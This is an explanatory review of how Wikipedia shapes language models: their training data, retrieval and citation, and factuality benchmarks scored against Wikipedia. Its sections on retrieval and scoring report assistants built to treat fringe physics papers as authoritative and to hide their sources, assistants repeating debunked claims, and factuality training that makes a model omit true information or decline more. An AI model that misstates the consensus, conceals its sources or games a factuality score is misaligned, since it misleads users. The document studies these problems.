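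Soofi S's developers trained it on a set of synthetic text that includes Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic material, along with mathematics and competition problems. They repeated the set five times, which brought it to 5.9% of the first training phase. The rewrites make up an unknown share of that 5.9%.

Rewriting can change how certain a claim sounds before a new model trains on it. A question-writing model might turn Wikipedia's qualified sentence on genetically modified food into "Is genetically modified food safe?" with the answer "Yes". This would remove the qualification, and a program that searched for copies of the sentence wouldn't find one.

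### Facts

A model trained on Wikipedia's homeopathy article could learn what homeopaths do, the impersonal tone of an encyclopedia, or the judgment that scientists reject the practice. It could learn any of these without the others, so evidence that it learned one doesn't necessarily show that it learned the rest.

The evidence is best for facts. *Polyglot or Not?* (2023) tested how well LLaMA recalled facts in different languages and sampled each language's Wikipedia. LLaMA tended to do better in languages whose sampled pages mentioned more of the tested subjects on average (a correlation of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). This suggests that LLaMA learned some of the facts from Wikipedia, but languages with detailed Wikipedias also tend to have more books, news and websites, and it could have learned them there.

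*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) comes closer to showing cause and effect. In it, researchers continued training a model on Persian text after removing every mention of the subjects they planned to ask about, and the model then answered fewer questions correctly. Removing a similar amount of other text hardly changed its accuracy, so the loss came from the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. The experiment shows that the content of training text affects which facts a model learns, but it didn't test statements about scientific agreement.

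### Tone and the neutrality rules

If models absorbed Wikipedia's idea of neutrality along with its facts, they should recognise a sentence that breaks its neutrality policy. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested this with sentences that editors had rewritten for neutrality between 2004 and 2019. They showed three models either the original or the corrected version and asked whether it was biased or neutral. The best result was 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the text of the policy made no significant difference.

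Two of the models also erred in opposite directions, although both had probably been trained on a lot of Wikipedia text. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the sentences biased when given no examples, while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral. All three tended to label sentences biased because they contained loaded words, even when the sentence was only reporting those words. For instance, they wrongly flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite.

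GPT-4 did better when the researchers gave it a biased sentence to correct. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per sentence, compared with the editors' four. Even so, 147 paid participants chose the model's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. They were not experienced editors, and the model's many improvements to grammar and style may have influenced them.

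One of the original sentences said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. A Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which makes the claim stronger. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another, both of which fit Wikipedia's rules better than the editor's wording. This is only one example, but it shows that a model can differ from an editor without being wrong.

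Ashkinaze and colleagues looked only at biased language, so their results don't show whether a model can give a minority view its due weight or tell a fringe theory from a respectable hypothesis. Those tasks require knowledge of the sources, which a single sentence doesn't supply. The models they tested are also about three years old, and current ones may do much better.

### How models respond to sceptical users

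*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, July 2026) examines how firmly models state a scientific consensus. It covers 135,000 responses on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some questions concerned accepted findings, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical and measured how often each response used language that asserts the consensus.

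None of the three models resorted to false balance to please a doubtful user in single exchanges about climate change, though this is a common worry. Llama's score for asserting the consensus nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's score rose by 0.054, and its tone softened. Mistral's score barely changed, rising by 0.002.

These scores come from counting phrases, so they measure emphasis more than accuracy. An automated judge that graded the same responses from 0 to 3 found almost no difference, because nearly all of them already supported the consensus. But when a judge compared pairs of Llama's responses, it picked the reply to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of cases, so the change in emphasis was noticeable.

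Llama was less reliable on vaccines. When the user was strongly sceptical, it used more consensus language to correct climate myths (up 0.133) but less to correct vaccine myths (down 0.050). Qwen's responses on accepted findings changed by about the same amount on both subjects. In five-turn conversations where the user grew more sceptical, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated accepted facts less firmly, though this result comes from only a few questions.

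Cheon also tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether it was answering a neutral or a strongly sceptical user. The classifier was right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's wording may have stayed the same because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. A steady answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned that a question is settled.

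The study never mentions Wikipedia, so it doesn't trace any of this behaviour to it. The three models differ in their training data and in the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, which can include rewards for high factuality scores. All three were probably trained on Wikipedia, and if so, its text alone can't explain why one became three times as assertive while another didn't change. Larger models may also behave differently.

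### An experiment that could trace the effect

Researchers could test whether Wikipedia's wording affects a model's judgment of consensus by training two models, one with the relevant articles in its training data and the other with the same amount of unrelated text in their place. Everything else would stay the same, including the order of the remaining documents.

The researchers would also have to remove copies, quotations and synthetic questions based on the articles. The removal in the Persian experiment was less thorough, so its researchers couldn't tell whether the model had transferred the facts from English or learned them from Persian text they had missed.

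Removing an article takes away its facts, tone and judgment together. The researchers could therefore train a third model on the same articles with only the statements about agreement changed, for example from "homeopathy is a pseudoscience" to "some scientists regard homeopathy as a pseudoscience". They would then ask every model, with retrieval switched off, how many experts accept each claim. They should ask both before and after the later training, which might erase the difference, and repeat each run with different random starting values, because two models can differ slightly by chance.

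No published experiment appears to have done this for judgments of scientific consensus. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) used a method that takes less computing, in which researchers made a trained model unlearn one kind of text at a time, such as books or scientific papers, and then retested it. But its tests covered skills such as common sense, reading and factual recall. The Persian experiment is closer in design, though it also concerns facts rather than judgments of consensus.

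A small version of the consensus experiment should be affordable. To test a new source, Olmo 3's developers typically finish training a model on 5 billion tokens from that source and 5 billion from the web, then compare it with a model that finished on web pages alone. Researchers could test two wordings of Wikipedia's science articles in the same way, repeating the articles or adding other text to reach the required length. This would measure only the added effect of late exposure, because the starting model would already have been trained on Wikipedia. Measuring the whole effect would require training the models from scratch.

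## What happens when a model looks up Wikipedia while answering

A model's training data stops at some date, but retrieval lets the model use the current version of an article. If editors correct a claim about a vaccine in the morning, an assistant could repeat the corrected version that afternoon. However, the text passes through several steps before it reaches the reader, and each can remove the words that show how settled the claim is.

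*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Software turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine finds candidate pages, and a ranking program picks the most promising ones. A language model then writes an answer from the selected passages and adds citations. Companies publish few details, so researchers mostly work from the queries, links and answers they can see.

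### From the question to a query

The model first decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it answers from what it retained from training. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825 of them, Grok 4.3 for 766, DeepSeek v4-flash for 584 and GPT-5.3 for 140. In conversations donated by volunteers, ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions.

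Searching doesn't always help, either. An automated judge rated the answers' factual accuracy out of 5. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3 chose to search, it scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without.

The model then shortens the question into a search query. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all search queries had fewer than about 15. Suppose someone asks whether scientists' agreement on genetically modified food also covers a new crop that nobody has tested. The query "GM food safety scientific consensus" would probably find the right Wikipedia article, but it leaves out the new crop, so nothing in it would make the ranking program favor a passage about testing.

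Models often send several queries, and Amani and colleagues found that the later ones tend to add dates, places and names. These details help with a question about a particular product, but they may not restore a condition that was dropped, such as "before anyone has tested it".

### Which passages the model receives

The search tools return few pages per query, on average from about 5 for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) finds that Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries Google puts above its search results) are less likely than ordinary Google Search to use government and educational sites. A model may therefore retrieve a Wikipedia article on a disease but not the official report that would confirm or correct it.

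Many systems also cut long pages into passages and give the model only those that best match the query. Wikipedia's editors write for people who can see the whole page, so a passage can easily lose its context.

A model that retrieves only part of an article can lose the attribution, among other things. Suppose an article says that Jacques Halbronn considers Nostradamus's *Prophecies* later forgeries, gives his reasons over several sentences, and then adds that most specialists disagree. A passage from the middle would contain the reasons without Halbronn's name or the specialists' disagreement.

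An article may also explain an idea in one section and what experts think of it in another. If someone asks how homeopathic remedies are supposed to work, the best match is the section that explains homeopaths' theory. The model could receive a clear explanation of the theory and none of the evidence against it.

A maintenance tag questioning an article's neutrality usually sits at the top of the page, so a passage from further down won't include it. Systems that search a prepared copy of Wikipedia may have no tags at all. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who prepare Wikipedia for training typically remove them. Losing the tags matters less because they can be wrong. The same researchers checked 261 tags that marked contradictions and confirmed only 130.

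Developers could prevent some of these losses by attaching the article's title, section heading and lead to every passage. The lead of the homeopathy article alone would show that scientists reject the theory. However, the model would have to process more text for each question.

### When two passages disagree

A few percent of Wikipedia's claims contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, so a model will sometimes receive two passages that can't both be true. Hou and colleagues built 253 test cases from contradictions that editors had tagged. In one, the first passage says three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the second says two. In another, the passages give different numbers of survivors from the sinking of the *Lusitania*, but the reader has to do a subtraction to notice.

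The researchers marked five models' answers to 48 of the cases by hand. When the models saw only one of the two passages, they gave that passage's answer 83 to 98% of the time. So the same model might say "three monks" or "two monks" depending on which passage the search tool picked.

When the models had both passages, they reported the conflict without favouring one side in only 2 to 10% of cases. They usually gave one answer or showed a preference for it. Telling them to watch for contradictions raised the rate from 10% to 44% for Llama 3 70B, the best model, but only from 6% to 10% for GPT-4. Llama's improvement came mainly from obvious conflicts, and it still handled only 18% of those that required reasoning.

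All five models are long out of date, so the percentages are not estimates for today's assistants. The test was easier than real retrieval in one respect, because the researchers edited each passage to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.

Statements about expert agreement can be harder to reconcile than numbers, because they may differ without contradicting each other. Those in Wikipedia's article on the laboratory-leak theory are an example, since a natural origin can be the scientific consensus even though a minority of scientists favour a leak.

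### How search changes the tone of an answer

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied answers to 11,000 real Google queries. GPT-4o-mini used tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often when it could search than when it couldn't. Google's AI Overviews used them 60% less often than GPT-4o-mini did without search.

The researchers suggest that the answers are less cautious than their sources warrant, but this comparison can't show that because the baseline was a model answering from memory. Its hedging may reflect uncertainty, and a good source can justify firmer wording. Google's summaries also come from a different model, so search may not explain the whole difference. Words of certainty such as "always" also became rarer, by 30% and 50%, though tentative words declined more sharply.

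A more direct test would take Wikipedia passages that contain a qualification, such as "in animals" or "according to one study", and count how many of the qualifications the model keeps in its answers.

Huang and colleagues also scored how strongly each cited page supported the statements in an answer. Wikipedia pages scored 2.6 percentage points above the average cited page in GPT-4o-mini's answers and 5.4 points above it in AI Overviews. Government pages scored below average in both. This suggests that Wikipedia contributes more to an answer than its place in a list of links implies. But the researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, which gives long pages more chances to match. When they averaged over all of a page's passages instead, long pages lost most of their advantage. Wikipedia's articles are often long, so the scoring method may account for some of their higher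 scores.

### What the citations leave out

A citation doesn't necessarily show where a claim came from. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and looked for support for each one. The citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any page the researchers could check, and these claims scored lowest for accuracy.

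If a page the model didn't cite supports its answer, that doesn't prove the model used the page, since many websites state the same facts. But an answer without a Wikipedia link may still draw on Wikipedia, because the model may have read the article and cited something else, or learned the claim from it in training.

More citations don't make an assistant more accurate, either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested assistants on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate but the third-highest accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate but ranked fifth in accuracy (85.0%).

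A link to Wikipedia normally opens the current version of the article, which may no longer contain the sentence that the model read. Wikipedia keeps a permanent address for every old version, so an assistant could link to the exact text it used.

### How often assistants cite Wikipedia

Counts of Wikipedia citations vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. If every answer has ten citations and half the answers cite Wikipedia once, Wikipedia appears in 50% of answers but makes up only 5% of citations.

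In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment, and found that they cited Wikipedia more than any other site overall. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked three assistants about mental health in June and July 2026. The largest count comes from Ahrefs, a marketing firm that sells software for tracking which websites AI answers cite. The Verge published Ahrefs's figures in January 2026, and The News International repeated them in *ChatGPT and Google Gemini increasingly cite Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

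| Count | Questions | Assistant | Wikipedia's share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 Google queries | GPT-4o-mini with search | Cited for 49% of queries |
| Huang and colleagues | The same | Google AI Overviews | Cited for 28% of queries |
| Ahrefs, in The News International | 13.6 million prompts | ChatGPT | In about 21% of responses |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 on mental health, in English | ChatGPT | 6.1% of citations |
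| Nguyen and colleagues | The same | Perplexity and AI Overviews | At most 0.5% of citations each |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 712 on health, politics and the environment | Four assistants together | About 3.6% of citations |
| Liu and colleagues | 120 on products, technology, news and opinion | ChatGPT | 3.2% of citations |

The 49% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Huang and colleagues took their queries from Natural Questions. Google's researchers built that collection only from questions with a Wikipedia page among the top search results. The 6.1% may be unstable, because a large part of ChatGPT's citations came from a few answers with very long lists of links.

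Perplexity hardly ever cites Wikipedia in answers about mental health, while ChatGPT cites it fairly often. Anyone who wants to know how much an assistant depends on Wikipedia for a subject needs to count how often that assistant cites it on that subject.

Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in about 263,000 of the 13.6 million ChatGPT responses, or 1.9%, compared with nearly 2.9 million for English Wikipedia. Storyboard18 adds that these responses cited roughly 95,000 different Grokipedia pages. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), also from Ahrefs, counts 24.9 million citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia across several assistants. That ratio is 70 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 for ChatGPT alone, mainly because Google's AI Overviews often cite Wikipedia and rarely cite Grokipedia.

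Profound, another marketing firm, put Grokipedia at only 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Part of the gap with Ahrefs's figure arises because Ahrefs counted responses and Profound counted citations. If each response had ten citations, Grokipedia's 1.9% of responses would be about 0.2% of citations, which is still at least ten times Profound's figure. The firms probably also tested different prompts, and either set may differ from what people ask.

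The average may also hide worse results on obscure subjects. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes a test by The Guardian in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. The model didn't cite Grokipedia when the newspaper prompted it to repeat well-known misinformation, such as false claims about the attack on the US Capitol. But it did cite it on more obscure subjects, and it repeated debunked claims about the historian Richard Evans. None of the reported examples was about science, but the same thing could happen with obscure scientific subjects, because they also have few good pages for a search tool to find.

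OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of public sources and that citations show which ones informed an answer. Citations let users spot Grokipedia when it is cited, but they don't reveal pages that the model read and left uncited. Users may also not realise that a page is old. Grokipedia's articles went months without updates in 2026, so an assistant that fetched one in August could have presented April's text as current.

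### Assistants supplied with fringe physics

Instead of the open web, a developer can give an assistant a fixed collection of documents to search, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or a set of scientific papers. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested what happens when the collection contains only fringe science.

They made two custom versions of ChatGPT, both using GPT-5.1 without web search. Two physicists chose ten papers for each version from viXra, an online repository for alternative views in science. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number (about 1/137) that describes the strength of electromagnetic forces.

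The physicists wrote five questions about the fine-structure constant and six about gravitational waves, such as whether the waves exist and whether anyone has detected them. They put the questions to the custom versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and marked each answer out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored from 6 to 10 and the fringe version from 0 to 2. The gap on the fine-structure constant was similar.

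Some of the bad answers began correctly. When asked whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, the fringe assistant said yes but then attributed the signals to something other than ripples in spacetime, an error that checking only the "yes" would have missed.

The answers about the constant misstated expert opinion as well as physics. The physicists' answer was that nobody yet knows whether a deeper law could explain it. The assistant said that one could, and that this was the consistent view "across the literature". That literature was the ten papers, which derive the constant from things as different as sphere packing, knots and the golden ratio. In its next answer, the assistant called the formulas "independent but mutually consistent", although they came from rival theories.

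The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the papers, because Collins and colleagues also instructed the assistants to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics. A third version with the papers but without those instructions might have mentioned that most physicists disagree, since GPT-5.1 could plainly give the mainstream answers. There were only 11 questions, and the physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers. The team didn't test the answers on the public, although its own non-physicists couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

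Whoever chooses the documents strongly influences what an assistant will describe as the literature. If the collection is Wikipedia, its editors have already made most of that choice through their sourcing rules, and an article on a fringe theory should state that experts reject it. A collection of papers by the theory's supporters may contain no such statement. A collection of sound but early laboratory studies would have a milder form of this problem, because few of them would report how widely other specialists accept the results. For questions about consensus, the collection therefore needs reviews or statements by expert bodies.

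Users also need to be able to see what is in the collection. In this experiment they couldn't have seen this, because the assistants were instructed not to give references that led back to viXra.

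## Scoring models' factual claims against Wikipedia

Software can check thousands of a model's answers against Wikipedia without an expert reading any of them. The scores can differ from the model's real accuracy, especially when a true claim isn't in Wikipedia. How much this matters depends on how a test scores claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts.

### Three verdicts on a claim

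In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) published 185,445 short claims for models to check. A model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to do either. For the first two verdicts, it must also find the sentences that justify its choice.

Annotators wrote the claims from the introductions of about 50,000 popular articles in a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They took one sentence at a time, wrote a claim containing a single piece of information, and then wrote altered versions, for example by negating it, making it more general or swapping one name for another. In a separate step, annotators who knew which article a claim came from, but not which sentence, searched for evidence and chose the verdict. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, they found four wrong verdicts, and incomplete evidence in some other examples.

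FEVER's annotators had to set aside what they already knew. Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer was not enough to refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Under the guidelines, annotators had to label such a claim "not enough information" unless an article addressed the point directly. A model that treats every unmentioned claim as false will therefore do badly on FEVER.

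Many of the false claims in FEVER are true sentences with one detail changed. Doubtful health claims more often exaggerate a real study or leave out that it was done in rats, so a high score on FEVER is weak evidence that a model can recognise them.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Other tests, such as Google's well-known Natural Questions, use short questions and compare the model's answer with one that annotators found in Wikipedia. AmbigQA, another set, was meant to have only one correct answer per question.

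These tests assume that Wikipedia is internally consistent. Semnani and colleagues, who had found contradictions within Wikipedia, also looked for them in two datasets. They estimate that 4.0% (plus or minus 1.1 points) of AmbigQA's examples conflict with something else in the same copy of Wikipedia. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that also uses Wikipedia's tables, they estimate that 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported also conflict this way.

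One FEVEROUS claim concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515. A table in Wikipedia wrongly dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. The verdict on such a claim depends on which passage the annotator read, so a model that finds the other passage may interpret it correctly and still be marked wrong.

The rate in FEVEROUS is about twice the 3.3% the researchers found for single facts in Wikipedia. One possible reason is that a FEVEROUS claim can combine several facts. If each fact has a 3.3% chance of a contradiction, a claim with two independent facts has about a 6.5% chance.

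Errors at these rates matter little when one model scores 50% and another 80%, but they matter more near the top of the scale. If two models score 94% and 96% on a test where several percent of the answers are disputable, the gap may only reflect which model happened to rely on the same articles as the annotators.

### Long answers cut into atomic claims

Chatbots usually write paragraphs, which can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so marking whole sentences as right or wrong would lose a lot of detail. They divided each answer into atomic claims and checked every claim separately. The score is the answer's factual precision:

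P = S / T

An answer's factual precision is S/T, where T is the number of atomic claims in the answer and S is the number that the chosen reference supports. If an answer contains 30 claims and Wikipedia supports 21, its factual precision is 70%. A model's overall score is its average factual precision over the prompts it didn't decline.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the statements in the reference don't conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a paper on an open-source version, still lists all three assumptions.

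Min and colleagues tested systems on biographies because these consist largely of specific, objective facts, and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. They asked three systems to write about 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use.

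ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Models know less about obscure people, but Wikipedia also tends to have shorter articles about them, so some of the unsupported claims may have been true. Perplexity, which didn't have to rely on memory, also had a sharp drop in its score.

The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims more closely. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven others, the annotators rejected the claim because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it presumably would have if the claim were true. For example, one claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither her article nor the film's mentions this. In three more cases, the annotators were mistaken. For example, they rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*,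 which is in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in the one on Arbore.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per answer, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. It was less reliable on individual claims, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out in an average.

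### From Wikipedia to web search

Later metrics still used atomic claims but checked them against the web instead of Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE, in which a language model checks claims with Google Search. As Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, SAFE also rewrites vague claims, for example by naming the person and the prize in "she won it twice", and discards claims that aren't relevant to the question.

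VeriScore followed in 2024. According to the VeriScore paper, SAFE's relevance check also threw out many verifiable claims. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims, using the surrounding sentences for context. The version that Amatya and colleagues used compares each claim with ten search results.

Factual precision has another weakness that web search doesn't fix. A model that writes one safe sentence can score 100%. SAFE and VeriScore can therefore be combined with a measure of recall, R = min(1, S / K), where K is the number of supported claims that a sufficiently detailed answer should contain. The combined score is F1@K:

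F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

*HalluLens* reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8%) but an F1@64 of only 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, presumably because Haiku gave fewer facts.

The choice of K is partly subjective. Amatya and colleagues found that some ways of choosing it changed F1@K by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the same answers.

### Whole articles

Some current tests require models to write a complete article. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not been trained on them. They chose 100 of the 304 that had reached "Good Article" status, which requires passing a review against Wikipedia's criteria for writing,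 coverage, neutrality and verifiability. The researchers call these articles expert-level, but the reviewers are volunteer editors who may not be experts on the subject.

One measure reverses FActScore by calculating the share of facts in the Wikipedia article that also appear in the agent's article. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest coverage, at only 30.8%. On parasitic ants, agents described general ideas well but missed precise figures, such as numbers of genes. The coverage scores are hard to interpret without knowing how a second article by human editors would score, since two good articles can include different facts.

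Wang and colleagues also counted statements that contradicted Wikipedia and treated them as falsehoods. Their share ranged from 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research to 24.7% for a system based on GPT-4.1. However, where the agents gave usable citations, only 3 to 7% of their statements contradicted the cited sources, so in some cases the agent may have accurately reported a source that disagrees with Wikipedia.

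The designs treat a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia very differently:

| Test | What the model does | Effect of a true claim that Wikipedia lacks |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Gives a verdict on a claim | "Not enough information" is the correct verdict |
| Question sets | Answers a short question | The question normally isn't in the set |
| FActScore | Writes a long answer | The claim lowers the score as much as a false one |
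| Wiki Live Challenge | Writes an article | The claim doesn't count towards coverage |

### When the less accurate answer wins

FActScore's treatment of missing claims can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose two models answer the same question, and every claim that Wikipedia supports is true:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Atomic claims | 20 | 8 |
| True claims | 16 (80%) | 6 (75%) |
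| Claims that Wikipedia supports | 6 (30%) | 5 (62.5%) |

Answer A is more accurate and contains ten more true claims than B, but B's factual precision against Wikipedia is more than twice as high because ten of A's true claims aren't in the encyclopedia.

Adding recall doesn't necessarily help. With K set at 10, A would have an F1 of 0.89 and B 0.67 if the checker labeled every claim correctly. Against Wikipedia, A gets 0.40 and B 0.56.

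Scoring each claim as supported, refuted or undecided makes the problem easier to see. If Wikipedia contradicted every false claim, it would refute 20% of A's claims and 25% of B's, which puts A ahead again. But it would leave half of A's claims undecided, showing that Wikipedia was a poor reference for A. In practice, Wikipedia won't mention some of the false claims either.

### How often Wikipedia can't decide

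*LLMpedia* shows how common undecided claims can be. In early 2026, GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory for the study. It started with the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects that article linked to, and so on. Wikipedia covered only 56.7% of a random sample of 1,000 subjects.

For those 567 articles, another model compared up to ten claims from each with Wikipedia. It judged 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% undecidable. The researchers also calculated precision a second way, counting only the claims that Wikipedia could settle, and got 97.1% for the same articles.

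Undecidable claims became more common as the model moved away from its starting point, Bush. For subjects one link away, Wikipedia supported 94.0% of claims and 4.0% were undecidable. For subjects six links away, it supported 56.0% and 43.0% were undecidable. The refuted share never rose above 2%.

The researchers conclude that the problem is Wikipedia's coverage and not hallucination (a model making things up). The verdicts can't show that, because an invented detail about an obscure engineer would also be undecidable. The *LLMpedia* demonstration paper of September 2026 says more cautiously that such claims could be either real knowledge or plausible invention. In one article it includes, on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims, and the other six were undecidable from Wikipedia. Selected websites supported five of those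 six.

The team also searched selected websites for the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia. They found usable evidence on 311 of them, and it supported 57.6% of the claims about those 311. So a claim's absence from Wikipedia is poor evidence that it is false, but many of these claims remain unconfirmed even after a wider search.

### The same answers with a different reference

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They applied each to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used VeriScore to evaluate the biographies it wrote and its answers to other factual requests. None of the methods substantially improved on the original model.

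The researchers then checked the biographies again, using the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia instead of web search. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims the web had supported, though the web supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the methods that wrote long answers. For the original model, precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5.

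The ranking also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the original model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A team using only Wikipedia could have reported that FactGRPO made the model more factual.

Some of the claims that lost support were probably irrelevant. When a model had little information about a person, it often added true statements about something else. Web search would confirm these, but the person's Wikipedia article wouldn't contain them. Removing irrelevant claims lowered web-based precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points, so they can explain only part of the drop.

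Errors in the checking also explain some of it. Two of the researchers judged a sample of claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 76% of the program's "supported" verdicts from Wikipedia and 78% of its "unsupported" ones. For web search, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones, so even the web-based scores were probably too low.

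An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *FactAlign* (2024), which introduced one of the five methods, reports that replacing Google Search with Wikipedia in SAFE had very little effect. The numbers of supported and unsupported claims correlated with those from the original version at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

However, scores from two references can correlate highly even if one reference supports far fewer claims, as long as both rank the answers similarly. *FactAlign* also tested general topics instead of people, and its search wasn't limited to a single article. Amatya and colleagues got a similar result when they tested FactAlign's released model on such topics. It gained 2.7 points over its starting model with web search and 3.1 with an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages. Searching all of Wikipedia may therefore be a reasonable substitute for searching the web on well-covered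 topics, but checking a person's life against one article is not.

### The case for Wikipedia as a reference

Researchers can download Wikipedia for free and search it on their own computers, while SAFE and VeriScore have to run web searches for each claim. *FactAlign* gives limited resources and budget as the reason for switching from web search to Wikipedia.

A saved copy of Wikipedia also stays the same, so if a model's score rises between March and September, researchers can rule out a change in the reference. With web search, a new page or a different ranking of results could be responsible. The LongWiki test in *HalluLens* needs a fixed reference for another reason. It measures whether a model departs from text it was probably trained on, which researchers can't check against a constantly changing web.

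Anyone can also get the same copy of Wikipedia and check a disputed verdict against it, whereas a web page may have changed or disappeared by then. Web results can also include sites that copied the claim from Wikipedia or from a chatbot.

Using a saved copy of Wikipedia doesn't make the whole test repeatable, because the claims extracted from an answer can vary between runs. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's claim extraction twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Saved copies also go out of date. FEVER uses Wikipedia articles from 2017, which contain nothing about COVID-19.

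These advantages make Wikipedia a good choice for comparing versions of one model on well-covered facts. Evaluators still need to report undecided claims separately, along with the number of claims per answer and how often the model declined to answer.

### What the scores reward in training

Developers also use factuality scores to train models, which makes flaws in the scores more serious. FLAME, for instance, ranks several answers to a factual question by their precision and trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. If the reference were Wikipedia, an answer could rank lower because it included true information that Wikipedia lacks. Over many such comparisons, a model could learn to leave that information out.

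A model trained for factuality could also learn to say less. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers trained several small models and checked their output against Wikipedia text. For biographies written by one of the models, Mistral-7B, the best method raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 76.6%. But the average biography shrank from 63.1 claims to 10.5, and the model declined 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%. Multiplying the averages suggests that the number of supported claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8. The shorter answers were partly by design, because the researchers had limited the length of the training examples to compare methods fairly.

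Training on Wikipedia's own text worked less well, reaching 54.9%. The best method used biographies the model had written itself, with claims removed if the model's internal activity suggested they were false.

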